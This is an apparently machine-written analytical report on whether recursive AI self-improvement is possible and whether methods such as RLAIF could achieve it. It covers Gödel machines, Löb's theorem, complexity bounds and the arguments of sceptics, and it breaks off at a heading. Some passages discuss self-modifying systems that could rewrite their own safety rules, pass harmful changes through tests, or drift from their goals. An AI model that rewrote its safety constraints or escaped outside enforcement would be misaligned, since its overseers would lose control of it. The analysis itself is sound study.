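# Is recursive self-improvement possible, and can a training method such as RLAIF achieve it?

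## What do the two claims say, and what would each have to show?

In recursive self-improvement, an AI system helps produce a better successor, and the gain makes the next improvement easier. The idea dates to the 1960s, as a thought experiment about machines that design machines. AI companies now discuss it as a possible result of their own work.

Arguments about recursive self-improvement often mix up two claims. The impossibility claim is that no AI system could carry it out by any method. A method claim is that one particular method will not produce it. One such method is reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), which trains a model on an AI model's judgments instead of people's. Evidence that RLAIF stalls may or may not apply to other methods. A proof that recursive self-improvement is possible would not settle whether RLAIF can achieve it.

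### Good's argument and present usage

The classic argument comes from the statistician I. J. Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), which defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow and leave human intelligence far behind. He wrote that the first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Vernor Vinge kept this proviso when he quoted the passage in *The Coming Technological Singularity*.

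The weak point is the step from "better machines" to "explosion". If people build a machine that designs better than they do, it can design a better machine, which can design a better one still. But this doesn't establish how large each improvement will be. If each is half as large as the one before, the improvements continue forever, but their total stays below twice the first improvement. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky notes that many later writers have questioned Good's "unquestionably". He treats the matter as a question of growth rates, specifically how much more intelligence a system gains by using its intelligence to improve itself.

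Good's argument is also conditional, since it assumes that an ultraintelligent machine already exists. His view on how to build one was separate. He thought that designers would need to understand more about the human brain or human thought, and he proposed a "subassembly theory" of meaning and recall, a modification of Donald Hebb's theory of cell assemblies in the brain. A reader can reject that theory completely and still accept the argument about machine design, so Good's paper already contains a general claim and a proposed method that can be judged separately.

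Current usage is more practical. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, a 2026 essay from the company that makes the Claude models, uses the term for an AI system that can design and develop its own successor fully autonomously. The essay adds that the company has not reached this point and that reaching it is not inevitable. Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026) highlighted the same scenario, in which each version of Claude builds the next without human involvement. Axios also cited a December 2025 blog post in which OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, described recursive self-improvement as potentially dangerous if researchers do not share information about it.

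Anthropic's definition requires less of the machine than Good's does, because skill at AI research would be enough. It also depends on who does the work, whereas Good cared about the pace of improvement. Full automation and faster progress can occur separately. A system might build its successors with no human help but gain less each time, and a laboratory in which people still choose the research directions might get faster with every generation of models. Anthropic describes a future of this second kind, with compounding gains under human direction, as the likely one. If each gain helps to produce the next, that future already fits the definition at the start, which requires only that the system *helps*, but Anthropic would not use the term until the system could do the whole job itself.

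The term "successor" is also ambiguous. A forum post, *What do people mean by "recursive self-improvement"?*, distinguishes an "easy" version, in which AI systems replace human researchers and develop other, better AI, from a "hard" version, in which a system changes its own architecture while keeping exactly the same memories and goals. The poster suspects that the hard version may be impossible with neural networks, but that would not rule out the easy version. One reply describes the two versions as part of a continuum and points to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, which by some accounts writes most of the code used to improve Claude Code. This report counts both kinds of successor, provided that the successor is better and that the gain helps produce the next one.

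### Four strengths of self-improvement

People use "self-improvement" for at least four things:

- One improvement: a system helps to produce a better version of itself, once.
- Repeated improvement: the better version helps to produce a better one again, and so on for many rounds.
- Improvement that speeds up the next: the better version is also a better improver, so the next gain takes less effort.
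- Growth without bound: the total passes any level that one cares to name, given enough rounds.

Three hypothetical loops show how far apart these are. Each loop gains 10 points in its first round, and every round takes the same time and money. The gains halve each round in the first loop, stay at 10 in the second, and grow by a fifth each round in the third. The running totals are as follows.

| Rounds completed | Gains halve | Gains stay at 10 | Gains grow by a fifth |
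|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 15 | 20 | 22 |
| 3 | 17.5 | 30 | 36.4 |
| 5 | 19.4 | 50 | 74.4 |
| 10 | 19.98 | 100 | 259.6 |

If the first gain is *g* and each later gain is *q* times the one before, the total after *n* rounds is *g*(1 − *qⁿ*)/(1 − *q*), or *ng* when *q* is 1. When *q* is below 1, the total approaches *g*/(1 − *q*) but never exceeds it. For example, if *g* = 10 and *q* = ½, the loop improves in every round forever, but its total gain never exceeds 20, so all the later rounds together add no more than the first.

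One round of an experiment is not enough to distinguish these loops, because all three gain 10 points in that round. A second round separates the halving loop from the other two, which total 20 and 22 points, but a measurement error of two or three points would still hide the difference between those two. On a test with a maximum score of 100, the fastest loop would reach the maximum in its seventh round and then appear to stall. Only a measure without a ceiling, such as the length of task that a model can finish, could show its continued growth.

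The items on the list also don't always build on one another. The loop with steady gains eventually passes every level, although it never speeds up. Another loop might speed up for ten rounds and then run out of chips, so it would accelerate without growing indefinitely.

Measuring the gain each system makes is not enough to show whether one improvement speeds up the next. A successor may be a better researcher than its parent and still add less, because its parent has already made the easy improvements. To test whether the successor is better at making improvements, one would give both the same starting system and the same budget, then compare how far each can improve it. Lu (2026), in *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents*, sets a similar standard for practical effectiveness, requiring better performance or lower cost in the successor while controlling for starting states,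 resources and assessment. Lu separates this from autonomy, which concerns whether the system itself chooses lasting changes to the mechanism that governs later revisions, so evidence of effectiveness is not evidence of autonomy, or vice versa.

So recursive self-improvement, as defined, need not produce an explosion. Each system could be better at making improvements than the last while the remaining problems get harder even faster. Anyone who claims that recursive self-improvement is impossible therefore has to specify which strength of it they are ruling out. Unbounded growth is the easiest to rule out, since the finite supply of energy and matter might be enough to prevent it, but that limit could be very far above anything that exists today.

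Chen, Wang and Qu make a related distinction in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a July 2026 preprint that surveys 1,250 papers from 2024 to 2026. They warn that "recursively self-improving" and "unboundedly self-improving" are different claims, and that a system's revision of itself supports only the first. They base this on a theorem in an earlier version of Lu's paper. As they read it, a system that keeps modifying itself from within stays inside its current "computational layer" unless it gains something like stable access to an outside source of answers.

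The distinction is sound, and the arithmetic above supports it without any theorem. The theorem shows less than the survey's wording suggests. Lu has since retitled and revised the paper, and now specifies that a layer contains every yes-or-no problem that some program could solve with the given resources, however long the program takes. A system could become a million times faster and more useful without leaving its layer. Lu therefore says that staying within a layer sets no quantitative upper limit on practical improvement. An "unbounded" system in the survey's sense would solve problems that no program with those resources could solve, which is far more unusual than passing every score on a scale.

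Chen and colleagues define "open-ended" recursive self-improvement more narrowly than Good's idea. They apply the term to systems that change the criteria or machinery of improvement along with themselves, with no fixed external standard. They call improvement against a fixed external standard bounded self-refinement. A system that sped up every round, but always against the same set of tests, might count as bounded self-refinement and still be recursive in Good's sense. Their conclusion that open-ended self-improvement meets limits in every respect that current evidence can measure therefore doesn't cover everything Good had in mind. They also caution that outsiders see the practice of the leading laboratories only through what the laboratories publish.

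### Training loops, closed loops and outside checks

Method claims in this debate are mostly about ways of training language models. Training begins with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next piece of text across a very large collection of documents. Reinforcement learning usually comes later. The model generates answers, something scores them, and training adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. RLAIF is reinforcement learning in which an AI model, called the judge, supplies the scores or preferences instead of people. The judge may be the same model that is being trained.

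A training loop is any procedure that generates outputs, scores them, updates the model on the scores and repeats. Self-improvement depends most on where the examples and scores come from. In a closed loop, the model supplies both. An outside check is a test of outputs whose result does not depend on how the model scores them, such as running a proof checker, executing a program or doing an experiment.

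Suppose a model writes a program to sort a list of names. In a closed loop, the model rereads the program and scores it nine out of ten. With an outside check, a computer runs the program on some lists and compares the results with the correct order, so the model's own score doesn't affect whether the program passes.

An outside check can still be wrong. Chen and colleagues rank the available signals and put proof checkers at the top, because a sound checker accepts no invalid proof. Test suites and program runs come next. They are reliable but incomplete, since a faulty program can pass every test written for it. Learned judges rank lower, and a model's own confidence or self-consistency comes last. Chen and colleagues find that demonstrated self-improvement tends to be stronger when the signal ranks higher, though they call this a qualitative pattern, not a measured law.

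RLAIF is a closed loop when the model in training both writes and judges its own examples. When a larger, separate model is the judge, the model in training gains information from it, and a rising score may only mean that the model in training is catching up with the judge. Anyone who claims that RLAIF will or will not lead to recursive self-improvement needs to say which arrangement they mean.

Chen and colleagues use "closed loop" in a different sense from the one above, to mean that no human reviews the improvements. A system that writes programs and keeps whatever passes the tests, without human review, is closed in their sense but not in the earlier one, because the tests are an outside check. A model that trains on its own grades while an engineer reviews the results and decides what to release is closed in the earlier sense but not in theirs.

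### What would settle each claim

The positive counterpart of the impossibility claim is the possibility claim, that some AI system could carry out recursive self-improvement by some method. The positive counterpart of a method claim is that the named method will achieve it.

| Claim | What it asserts | What would establish it | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impossibility claim | No AI system could carry out recursive self-improvement, by any method | A theorem or physical limit whose premises hold for every system that anyone could build | One working case, or a sound proof that a working case could exist |
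| Possibility claim | Some AI system could carry it out, by some method | One working case, or a sound proof that a working case could exist | A theorem or physical limit whose premises hold for every system that anyone could build |
| Method claim | One named method, such as RLAIF, will not produce it | A proof about that method; or experiments across model sizes, judges and many rounds in which the gains run out, for a reason that more scale would not remove | A run of that method, with nothing else added, in which each gain helps to produce the next |
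| Positive method claim | The named method will produce it | Such a run, which other groups can repeat | A proof about that method, or experiments of the kind that would establish the method claim |

Proving that recursive self-improvement is impossible requires an argument that covers even systems nobody has thought of yet, whereas a single example is enough to prove that it is possible. A theorem also applies only to systems that meet its assumptions, so one that assumes a system receives no information from the world does not apply to a system that runs experiments.

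The impossibility claim is that no method could produce recursive self-improvement. If that is true, RLAIF could not produce it, and therefore will not. The same reasoning applies to any other method, so the impossibility claim entails every method claim.

The reverse inference fails. If *R* is false for RLAIF, it is false for one value of *m* and may still be true for others. Even if every method tried so far had failed, an untried one might work. Repeated failures can be evidence about other methods, particularly if they have a cause that would also affect those methods, but this is a separate inference and needs its own support.

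The possibility claim is that *R*(*m*) is true for at least one *m*. It does not specify which, so proving it would not show that any particular method works. Three positions are consistent: no method works; some method works, and RLAIF is one that does; or some method works, but RLAIF does not. Someone who holds the third position can agree with sceptics about RLAIF and with Good about possibility.

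Geometry has a settled example of the same pattern. In 1837 Pierre Wantzel proved that no method using only a compass and an unmarked straightedge can divide every angle into three equal parts. The proof is final for those tools, but Archimedes had known how to do it with a ruler that had two marks on it.

A test of RLAIF also has to keep the method fixed. If someone adds a proof checker to RLAIF and the combination keeps improving, the result does not refute any claim about RLAIF alone. It does show that a modest addition can matter, and a sceptic who predicted that the combination would also fail would be wrong.

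### "Cannot" and "will not by a given date"

Forecasts are another source of confusion. A forecast is about what will happen by some date, and it can turn out right or wrong without settling what is possible. In 1965, in a passage that Vinge also quotes, Good judged it more probable than not that an ultraintelligent machine would be built within the twentieth century. That forecast was wrong, but its failure doesn't make his argument about what such a machine could do any stronger or weaker.

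If recursive self-improvement is impossible, it will not happen by 2030 or any other year. Waiting until 2030 would settle whether it happens by then, but no amount of waiting could show that it is impossible. A claim that a particular method will not achieve it also has no date. It means that the method would fail however long anyone ran it.

Anthropic's essay dates the point at which models build their successors to "20XX?", and it gives different kinds of reasons why progress might stall before then. One is that chip factories, electricity grids or computing power may not grow fast enough, which is a reason for delay. Another is that more computing power and data may be unable to instil the judgement of a great researcher. Progress would then have to wait for a new idea, perhaps a replacement for the Transformer, the architecture behind all current leading models. This second reason is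 a method claim about scaling, and the essay explicitly suggests that a different method might succeed. Anthropic considers a stall unlikely, though as a developer it has a stake in the matter.

The sceptical position that Chen and colleagues assemble from the literature divides in the same way. The first contention, that self-training without any external signal leads to degradation instead of explosive improvement, is a method claim about closed loops. The second, that limits on computing power and physics may prevent super-exponential growth even with an external signal, concerns the pace of improvement, not whether it can be recursive. The third, that current systems lack research taste and the ability to choose problems, describes the systems of 2026. Chen and colleagues point out that none of these results limits what bounded self-improvement can achieve under human direction. The results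 also don't establish the impossibility claim, which would need an argument covering every system and every source of information available to it.

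## Does any theorem rule out recursive self-improvement?

None of the theorems usually cited against recursive self-improvement rules it out. They limit what a program can prove about itself, what it can decide about other programs, and how much information it can create without input. But each theorem depends on premises that practical systems can usually avoid, and some of the theorems limit something other than capability.

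### The Gödel machine

Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, designed a program that can judge changes to its own code, including the code that does the judging, without contradiction. He named the design after the logician Kurt Gödel, whose self-referential formulas inspired it. A Gödel machine may rewrite any part of its own code, but only after it has proved that the rewrite is useful.

The machine starts with a problem solver, which deals with the outside world, and a proof searcher. It also has axioms that describe its hardware, its starting code, its environment and its utility function, which is a formula for success. A typical utility function is the total reward that the machine can expect over the rest of its life:

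*u* = E[*r*(*t*) + *r*(*t* + 1) + … + *r*(*T*)]

Here *r*(*t*) is the reward at the present step, *T* is the machine's last step, and E stands for the expected value. The machine works as follows:

1. The searcher generates a candidate rewrite and an attempted proof.
2. The proof must show that switching to the rewrite at a stated time gives higher expected utility than keeping the present code and continuing to search.
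3. If the proof succeeds and the stated time has not passed, the machine runs the rewrite, which may replace any of its software, including the proof searcher.
4. Otherwise the search continues.

The value of "continuing to search" includes every better rewrite that the searcher might find later, so the machine doesn't simply accept the first improvement it finds. Schmidhuber's global optimality theorem follows from this. If the axioms are consistent, any rewrite that passes has higher expected utility than continuing to search. The axioms must also be true of the hardware and environment, or the machine could prove things that are wrong. The proof accounts for the rewrite's effect on all later rewrites, so the machine doesn't need a second program to supervise the improver and a third to supervise the second.

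Schmidhuber also gives an example in which one improvement would help with the next. It may be easy to prove that doubling the speed of one of the searcher's subroutines is worth the short time the change takes. The machine would then find later proofs sooner, which in theory is a small amount of recursive self-improvement.

However, the theorem doesn't guarantee that the machine will ever change itself. Gödel showed that any consistent formal system of this kind, if it includes ordinary arithmetic, leaves some true statements without a proof. A Gödel machine must therefore ignore any improvement whose value it cannot prove, however much computing power it has. Schmidhuber notes that for some environments and utility functions, it never proves that any rewrite is useful. A rewrite that raises utility may also reduce capability. If the best policy is to repeat one simple action forever, the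 machine may delete its proof searcher.

Even when a useful proof exists, finding it could take far too long. The machine tries many proof-writing programs and gives longer ones a smaller share of its search time. If the programming language has 10 instructions, a program 30 instructions long gets about one part in 10³⁰. If that program needs a microsecond to write its proof, the search would take about 30 million billion years to finish running it. The machine might prove that a faster search method is worth adopting, but it would first have to find that proof with the slow method.

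Nobody has built a full Gödel machine, but the design is evidence that self-rewriting is coherent. Its difficulties come mostly from the requirement to prove that a rewrite is beneficial before making it, which other systems don't have to meet.

### The Löbian obstacle

Systems that do insist on proof have a further problem, which Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described in 2013 in a paper on "tiling" agents. These are agents that build successors like themselves, which build further successors in turn, as identical tiles cover a floor. LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* describes the problem as one of trust. In a deterministic logical system, an agent can trust its successors if it can prove that whatever they conclude will be true. A theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955 stands in the way:

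1. A parent system takes an action only if it can prove, in a formal system *F*, that the action is safe.
2. It wants to build a successor that follows the same rule and uses the same *F*.
3. It can't check the successor's actions one by one, because the successor will meet situations that the parent has not foreseen.
4. It therefore needs a general guarantee that, for any action, if *F* proves the action safe, the action is safe.
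5. Löb's theorem is that if *F* can prove "if *F* proves *S*, then *S*", then *F* can already prove *S*.
6. Let *S* be "this action is safe". If *F* could prove the guarantee for every action, *F* would prove that every action is safe, including the dangerous ones.
7. So if *F* is reliable, the parent cannot prove the guarantee, and its own rule stops it from building the successor.

The successor might be safe even though the parent can't prove that the successor's conclusions are reliable. The parent can't prove this about its own future conclusions either. If the parent uses a stronger system, with an extra axiom that *F* is reliable, it can trust a successor that uses *F*. But each successor must then use a weaker system than its parent, so a fixed number of extra axioms eventually runs out.

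A system can avoid part of the difficulty by proving only that its new code is no worse than the old. Schmidhuber describes a relaxed Gödel machine that may switch to new code after such a proof. A successor that provably makes the same choices as its parent would pass, even without a proof that those choices are good. That would allow changes such as tidying the code, but not a successor that reasons in new ways.

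*From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (Yampolskiy, 2015) lists Löb's theorem and the "procrastination paradox" among many suggested obstacles. In the paradox, a system that judges making a change later to be just as good as making it now may put the change off forever. This assumes the system loses nothing by waiting, but a system that earns reward at every step of a limited life would lose something.

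The Löbian obstacle applies to a system that acts only on what it can prove and whose successor uses logic at least as strong as its own. Real systems need not act only on proof. For example, Paul Christiano and colleagues proposed in 2013 that a system could assign probabilities to statements about its own reasoning, which avoids part of the problem. The obstacle makes it harder to be certain that each successor will keep to its parent's standards. That matters for Good's proviso that the first ultraintelligent machine be docile, but a system without such certainty could still build a more capable successor.

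### Rice's theorem and judging improvements

A self-improving system also needs a way to tell better programs from worse ones. Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1953 that no algorithm can decide any non-trivial property of what programs compute, meaning any property that some programs have and others don't. Meeting a given standard of performance is such a property, so no procedure can correctly determine for every program whether it meets the standard.

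The reason is Alan Turing's halting problem. A program could first run some unrelated calculation and then, if the calculation finishes, behave exactly like a program that meets the standard. An evaluator can judge this program correctly only by working out whether the calculation finishes, and Turing proved that no algorithm can do that in every case.

Yampolskiy raises Rice's theorem against systems that search through all possible programs for a more intelligent one. The theorem implies that every evaluator fails on some programs, but a self-improving system doesn't need an evaluator that never fails. It can accept only the programs it can confirm are improvements and discard the rest. It would miss some good ones, as a Gödel machine does. Human programmers have no general method for judging arbitrary programs either, and they have been improving software for decades.

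Time limits weaken the objection further. If the standard concerns what a program does within an hour, the evaluator can run it for an hour and check. Schmidhuber similarly argues that the theorem concerns functions with infinitely many possible inputs, while a real machine meets a limited number of events in its lifetime. However, a program may behave differently in cases that nobody tried.

### Mahoney's information argument

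Another argument is that a program cannot create much information by itself. Information is usually measured by algorithmic (Kolmogorov) complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given object. The essay *Complexity and Intelligence* treats this argument as one of several Gödel-inspired challenges to self-improving minds.

Mahoney (2008), in *Is there a model for RSI?*, asked for a simulated world in which agents improve their own intelligence. He excluded agents that make random changes and leave selection to an external fitness test, and agents that receive outside information on how to improve. According to Yampolskiy, he then analysed programs with a goal that assigns a number to each output. One program improves on another if it scores higher at some time and never scores lower. A recursively self-improving program is the first in an infinite sequence in which each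 program writes the next, and each new program improves on the one before.

Mahoney's result is that the algorithmic complexity of the *n*th program is at most O(log *n*), meaning that it grows no faster than a constant multiple of the logarithm of *n*. The reasoning is short. To specify the *n*th program, one doesn't need its text. One needs only the first program, an instruction to run each program in turn and take its output, and the number *n*. If *K* stands for algorithmic complexity and *c* is the fixed length of the first program and the instruction, then

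*K*(*Pₙ*) ≤ *c* + O(log *n*)

For large *n* the constant is negligible, which gives Mahoney's form of the bound. Writing *n* in binary takes about log₂ *n* digits, so a million rounds of rewriting add about 20 bits and a billion rounds add about 30.

Yampolskiy takes the bound to imply that recursive self-improvement, though possible in theory, would yield very little knowledge gain in practice. In a September 2008 message titled *A model of RSI*, Mahoney reported writing a "rather trivial" self-improving program. One reader replied that "rewriting itself" was only an illusion, because there is no real difference between a program and its data.

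Such a program can be trivial. Leaving running time aside, suppose that version *i* of a program prints the time plus *i* and writes a copy of itself with *i* raised by one. If the goal rewards large numbers, each version scores higher than the last, forever, but only the version number in the program changes. Wang's *A Theoretical Baseline of Recursive Self-improvement* gives a less artificial formal model and shows that one system in a restricted class is computable. Self-improvement is mathematically possible in these settings, but these results don't establish whether it would be useful.

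The weak point in the argument is the link between complexity and capability. In checkers, which researchers have solved by computer, a short program could in principle play perfectly by working through every line of play, though it might take years over a single move. Suppose it does this once and stores the best moves in a table for its successor. The successor can then play perfectly against the clock, which the original program can't, yet it has almost no new algorithmic information, because the rules and the search program already determine the whole table. Conversely, a file of random coin flips has very high complexity but no skill.

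A commenter on *Contra Anton on Kolmogorov complexity and recursive self improvement* makes the same point about time. A newly built machine could run much faster than a simulation of it. Building it could therefore bring a gain even if, as the complexity argument holds, a machine can build only machines that it could already simulate. In *What would be the simplest system capable of recursive self improvement*, Mahoney had also asked whether a simpler program could use brute-force computation to make up for having less knowledge.

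The premise that the system receives no outside input is also easy to drop, because almost every AI system reads data, which can give it information it could not have computed for itself. Mahoney's bound applies most strongly to a program that takes no input and is meant to discover facts about the world by rewriting itself. A related theorem, the data-processing inequality, concerns what a model can learn from its own outputs.

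### Tests and data instead of proofs

A system can therefore avoid most of these limits by taking in data and by accepting changes to itself based on test results instead of proofs. Even the Gödel machine takes in data, since Schmidhuber lets it treat its own observations as theorems.

His earlier success-story algorithm relied on measurement. The learner modifies itself, and from time to time the algorithm checks whether reward has come in faster since each modification, undoing the modification if it has not. Schmidhuber reports that learners of this kind solved a complex task by self-modification alone, but he considers the Gödel machine theoretically much more powerful, because measured success does not show that a change was the best one available. More recent systems also use tests, including the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that edits its own code.

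Systems that rely on tests lose the guarantee that a proof from true axioms provides, because harmful rewrites sometimes pass tests. Suppose each round has an independent 1 per cent chance of accepting a harmful change. The chance of accepting none in 100 rounds is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. A system could instead limit the risk to 0.5 per cent in the first round and halve the limit in each later round. The total risk would then stay below 1 per cent forever, but each round would need more testing than the last, and the limit would apply only to the kinds of task in the tests. Yampolskiy worries about bugs that do no visible damage, since they are hard to detect and could build up over generations until they distort the system's judgement of its successors.

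Tests can also measure the wrong thing. In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, Wang, Piękos and colleagues studied coding agents that edit their own codebases. Earlier methods grew a tree of modified agents and favoured those with the highest benchmark scores, on the assumption that their descendants would also do well. Wang and colleagues identify a mismatch between an agent's score and its potential for further self-improvement, so a high-scoring agent may be a poor starting point for the next version. A benchmark score leaves out a modification's effects on later versions, which a Gödel machine's proof has to take into account. Wang and colleagues' method instead estimates how well an agent's descendants will do.

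None of this makes recursive self-improvement impossible. It does mean that a system working this way can fail, stall or drift from its original goals, so experiments are needed to find out whether it succeeds.

### The "introspection threshold"

Some arguments concern self-knowledge instead of proof. Yampolskiy points out that a squirrel is not smart enough to understand how a squirrel's brain works, and suggests that the complexity needed for self-improvement might always exceed what the system can understand. He adds that a system would need all of its memory to model itself, leaving none to record the result.

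In *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, a July 2026 preprint, Zhang, Yuan and Zhang use the idea to propose a threshold for self-improvement. They start from the mathematician John von Neumann's observation that machines below a critical size can build only simpler machines, while machines above it can build equal or superior ones. They argue that the equivalent for self-improvement is introspection, which they define as the ability to simulate one's own operation well enough to find and correct its faults.

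Their construction relies on Stephen Kleene's second recursion theorem, which guarantees that a program can obtain and use its own source code. The program can store a compact description of itself and expand it when needed, so it doesn't need to contain a second full copy. Zhang and colleagues' program reads its own code, simulates it for a limited number of steps so that the simulation ends, scores the result and writes a modified version.

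| Statement | Status | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| From such a program, some chain of rewrites leads to any source code at all | Theorem | Whether the changes are improvements, since the proof uses an evaluator that accepts everything |
| A finite system that can make any chosen edit to itself, with no outside supply of its own code, must hold a complete description of itself | Theorem, under those premises | Whether useful self-improvement needs this much control |
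| No evaluator can decide for every possible successor whether it is an improvement | Theorem, from Rice's | Whether an evaluator can recognise enough improvements |
| With a proof-based evaluator, the program is equivalent to a Gödel machine | Theorem | Whether it ever finds a useful proof |
| Only a system with this architecture can sustain recursive self-modification | Conjecture | Whether partial self-knowledge would be enough |
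| Below a critical level of self-modelling, systems degrade; at or above it, they keep improving | Informal claim | Whether there is a sharp threshold at all |
| Current language models have not been shown to cross the threshold | Reading of published experiments | What other architectures, or models combined with tools, could do |

The theorem about self-description is the most relevant to whether recursive self-improvement is impossible, but it requires a system that can write any content into any part of itself and gets none of its own code from outside. Those are demanding premises. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a system doesn't need the self-description if the environment supplies its code, but they regard such a system as dependent on outside support and so not autonomous. An AI agent in a laboratory could still read its training code from a disk and help produce its successor.

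One step of the proof is also questionable. It assumes that a system able to edit itself must be able to output its entire source code, because an edit that changes nothing would reproduce the whole text. But a program that edits one line of a file in place never has to output the other lines, and a system that designs a new model from scratch may not need a description of itself.

Zhang and colleagues write that the known computational limits bound recursive self-improvement "without precluding its existence". Their theorems imply that a program able to rewrite all of its code can also rewrite any safety rule in that code, so something outside the program must enforce any rule that has to hold unconditionally.

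### Physical limits

Computers need matter and energy, and signals inside them cannot travel faster than light. Yampolskiy concludes there is a definite upper limit on achievable intelligence, although he thinks we are obviously far from it. Seth Lloyd, a physicist he cites, calculated in 2000 that a kilogram of matter could perform at most about 5 × 10⁵⁰ elementary operations a second. A present-day AI chip performs roughly 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ arithmetic operations a second. The units are not quite the same, but even if the comparison is off by a factor of a thousand, it leaves room for about 100 doublings in speed. Engineers would run into problems with heat, materials and cost long before that.

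Such a limit rules out only unbounded growth. Improvement can still accelerate at first, and the limit doesn't determine how soon returns diminish.

Individual tasks have limits too. Nobody can improve on perfect play in checkers, and no amount of intelligence can solve a problem that Turing's methods show is unsolvable. Yampolskiy adds that if certain standard conjectures in complexity theory are true, some classes of problem will only ever have approximate solutions, and better answers will have to come from more hardware. A system that had reached all these limits could not improve further on those tasks, but it could already be far better than people at designing AI systems.

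Yampolskiy also mentions a broader argument from physics. If intelligence is a resource like time or space, a system that produces more of it might resemble a perpetual-motion machine. The comparison fails because conservation of energy applies to isolated systems, and a running computer constantly draws power from outside. No physical law conserves the quality of an algorithm either. A programmer can replace a slow sorting method with a fast one without slowing anything else down.

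### What a general proof would need

Yampolskiy sketches a general impossibility proof. Suppose a program cannot solve some problem, rewrites itself, and then solves it. The rewriting can count as part of the original program's solution, so the original program could solve the problem, which contradicts the assumption. Informally, an agent that can produce a more intelligent agent must already be as capable as that agent.

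This proof counts anything a program could eventually become able to do as something it can already do. By the same reasoning, a child who will one day teach herself calculus can already do calculus, and learning would be impossible. The proof doesn't rule out a program solving in an hour what an earlier version would have needed a century to solve. It also leaves out anything the program might learn from the world between versions.

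A sound proof would need a measure of capability that rises when systems become more useful. Algorithmic complexity doesn't qualify, because the checkers table barely raises it. The computational layers in Lu's theory don't either, because a system can become much faster without leaving its layer. A single scale may not exist. Yampolskiy asks how one would rank two programs when one is better at chess and the other at poker. The relevant skill for recursive self-improvement is improving AI systems, which narrows the problem but doesn't remove it.

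We can write the step from one system to the next as *Sₙ₊₁* = *U*(*Sₙ*, *Dₙ*), where *Sₙ* is the present system, *Dₙ* is what it learns from outside, and *U* is the rule that produces the successor. The rule might use proofs, tests, searches, experiments or the design of a completely new model. An impossibility theorem would have to show that for every system anyone could build, every rule and every source of data, gains never make further gains easier to produce.

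A theorem ruling out recursive self-improvement is harder to prove because human researchers already use experiments and outside information to build better AI systems. The theorem can't rule out improvement itself, so it would have to identify something that people contribute to this work and no machine could, or show that better AI researchers never make the next improvement easier.

Arguments in the other direction also depend on an assumption about those gains. According to Yampolskiy, the philosopher David Chalmers argued by induction that if one AI system can produce a slightly more capable one, enough repetitions lead to superintelligence. He assumed that each increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design the next system. No theorem about programs shows whether this assumption is true, because it depends on how quickly the remaining problems get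 harder.

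## Could returns diminish so fast that self-improvement dies out?

Returns could diminish that fast, but nobody has shown that they do. Many sceptics accept that an AI system could help build a better one, but expect each gain to require so much more effort than the last that the process dies out. They first argued by comparison with science, software and human intelligence, and economists have since turned their arguments into a question about a few measurable quantities. A September 2026 estimate implies that the feedback is a little over half as strong as it would need to be for progress to accelerate by itself. The inputs are so rough that replacing one of them with another published figure would reverse the conclusion.

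### Chollet, Chiang and Thorstad

François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the Keras programming library, published a well-known version of the sceptical view in 2017. He first called his essay *The Impossibility of Intelligence Explosion* and later changed "Impossibility" to "Implausibility", which fits the argument better.

Chollet argues that intelligence works only as part of a larger system of body, environment and culture. A human brain in an octopus's body would have little use for many of its abilities. Most of what people can do comes from language, books, tools and other people, so a better brain alone would soon be limited by the rest of the system.

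He also considers science, which already improves itself because discoveries supply tools for further discoveries. In his account, the resources going into science have grown exponentially while progress has stayed roughly linear, because researchers make the easy discoveries first, large fields are hard to coordinate, and newcomers need longer training. He sees the same pattern in software. Programmers have used software to write better software for decades, but its usefulness has not grown explosively.

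In a reply published that December, Yudkowsky pointed out that people can function on the Moon, although evolution never prepared them for it, because the Moon has enough in common with Earth for their learning to carry over. A mind doesn't have to suit every conceivable environment to be much more capable than people are in the actual one.

The history of science is also an imperfect guide, because it shows what happens when more people with the same kind of brain join a field. Recursive self-improvement would make the researchers better. Progress would still slow if problems got harder more quickly than the researchers improved, but Chollet's examples don't show whether that would happen.

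The writer Ted Chiang compared self-improving AI with compilers in a 2021 *New Yorker* essay, *Why Computers Won't Make Themselves Smarter*. A compiler translates a programmer's code into instructions a computer can run, and a good one produces fast programs. Suppose a programmer writes a good compiler and translates it with an old, poor one. The new compiler produces fast programs but runs slowly itself. If it then translates its own code, the resulting compiler also runs fast. Repeating this brings no further gain, and the next improvement has to come from a programmer with a new idea.

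Chiang's compiler really does improve itself, but only once, because it applies a fixed set of techniques and cannot invent others. The example is therefore evidence against recursive self-improvement in systems that apply a fixed procedure to themselves, but much weaker evidence against it in a system that could do the programmer's job. Chiang also argues that civilisations can improve recursively but individuals cannot, since people get better at solving problems by inventing tools, such as calculus, that others can use. But a company running a million copies of a model would resemble a civilisation more than an individual in this respect.

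*Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2022), by the philosopher David Thorstad, disputes a stronger claim, that self-improving systems will grow at an accelerating rate until they far exceed human intelligence. Thorstad argues that such a strong claim needs strong evidence, and that sustained acceleration is unlikely because ideas get harder to find, one slow part of a process can hold up the rest, and hardware eventually meets physical limits. He adds that large increases in computing power have produced only modest gains in performance. In chess, for instance, exponential growth in computing power has brought roughly linear growth in ratings.

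That last example depends on the scale. Chess ratings are logarithmic, with each 400 points multiplying a player's expected odds by about ten, so progress that looks linear in rating points is exponential in odds. Thorstad's point about ideas is easier to test. He draws on work by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who found that doubling the density of computer chips took more than 18 times as many researchers in the 2010s as in the early 1970s.

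### Chalmers's premise

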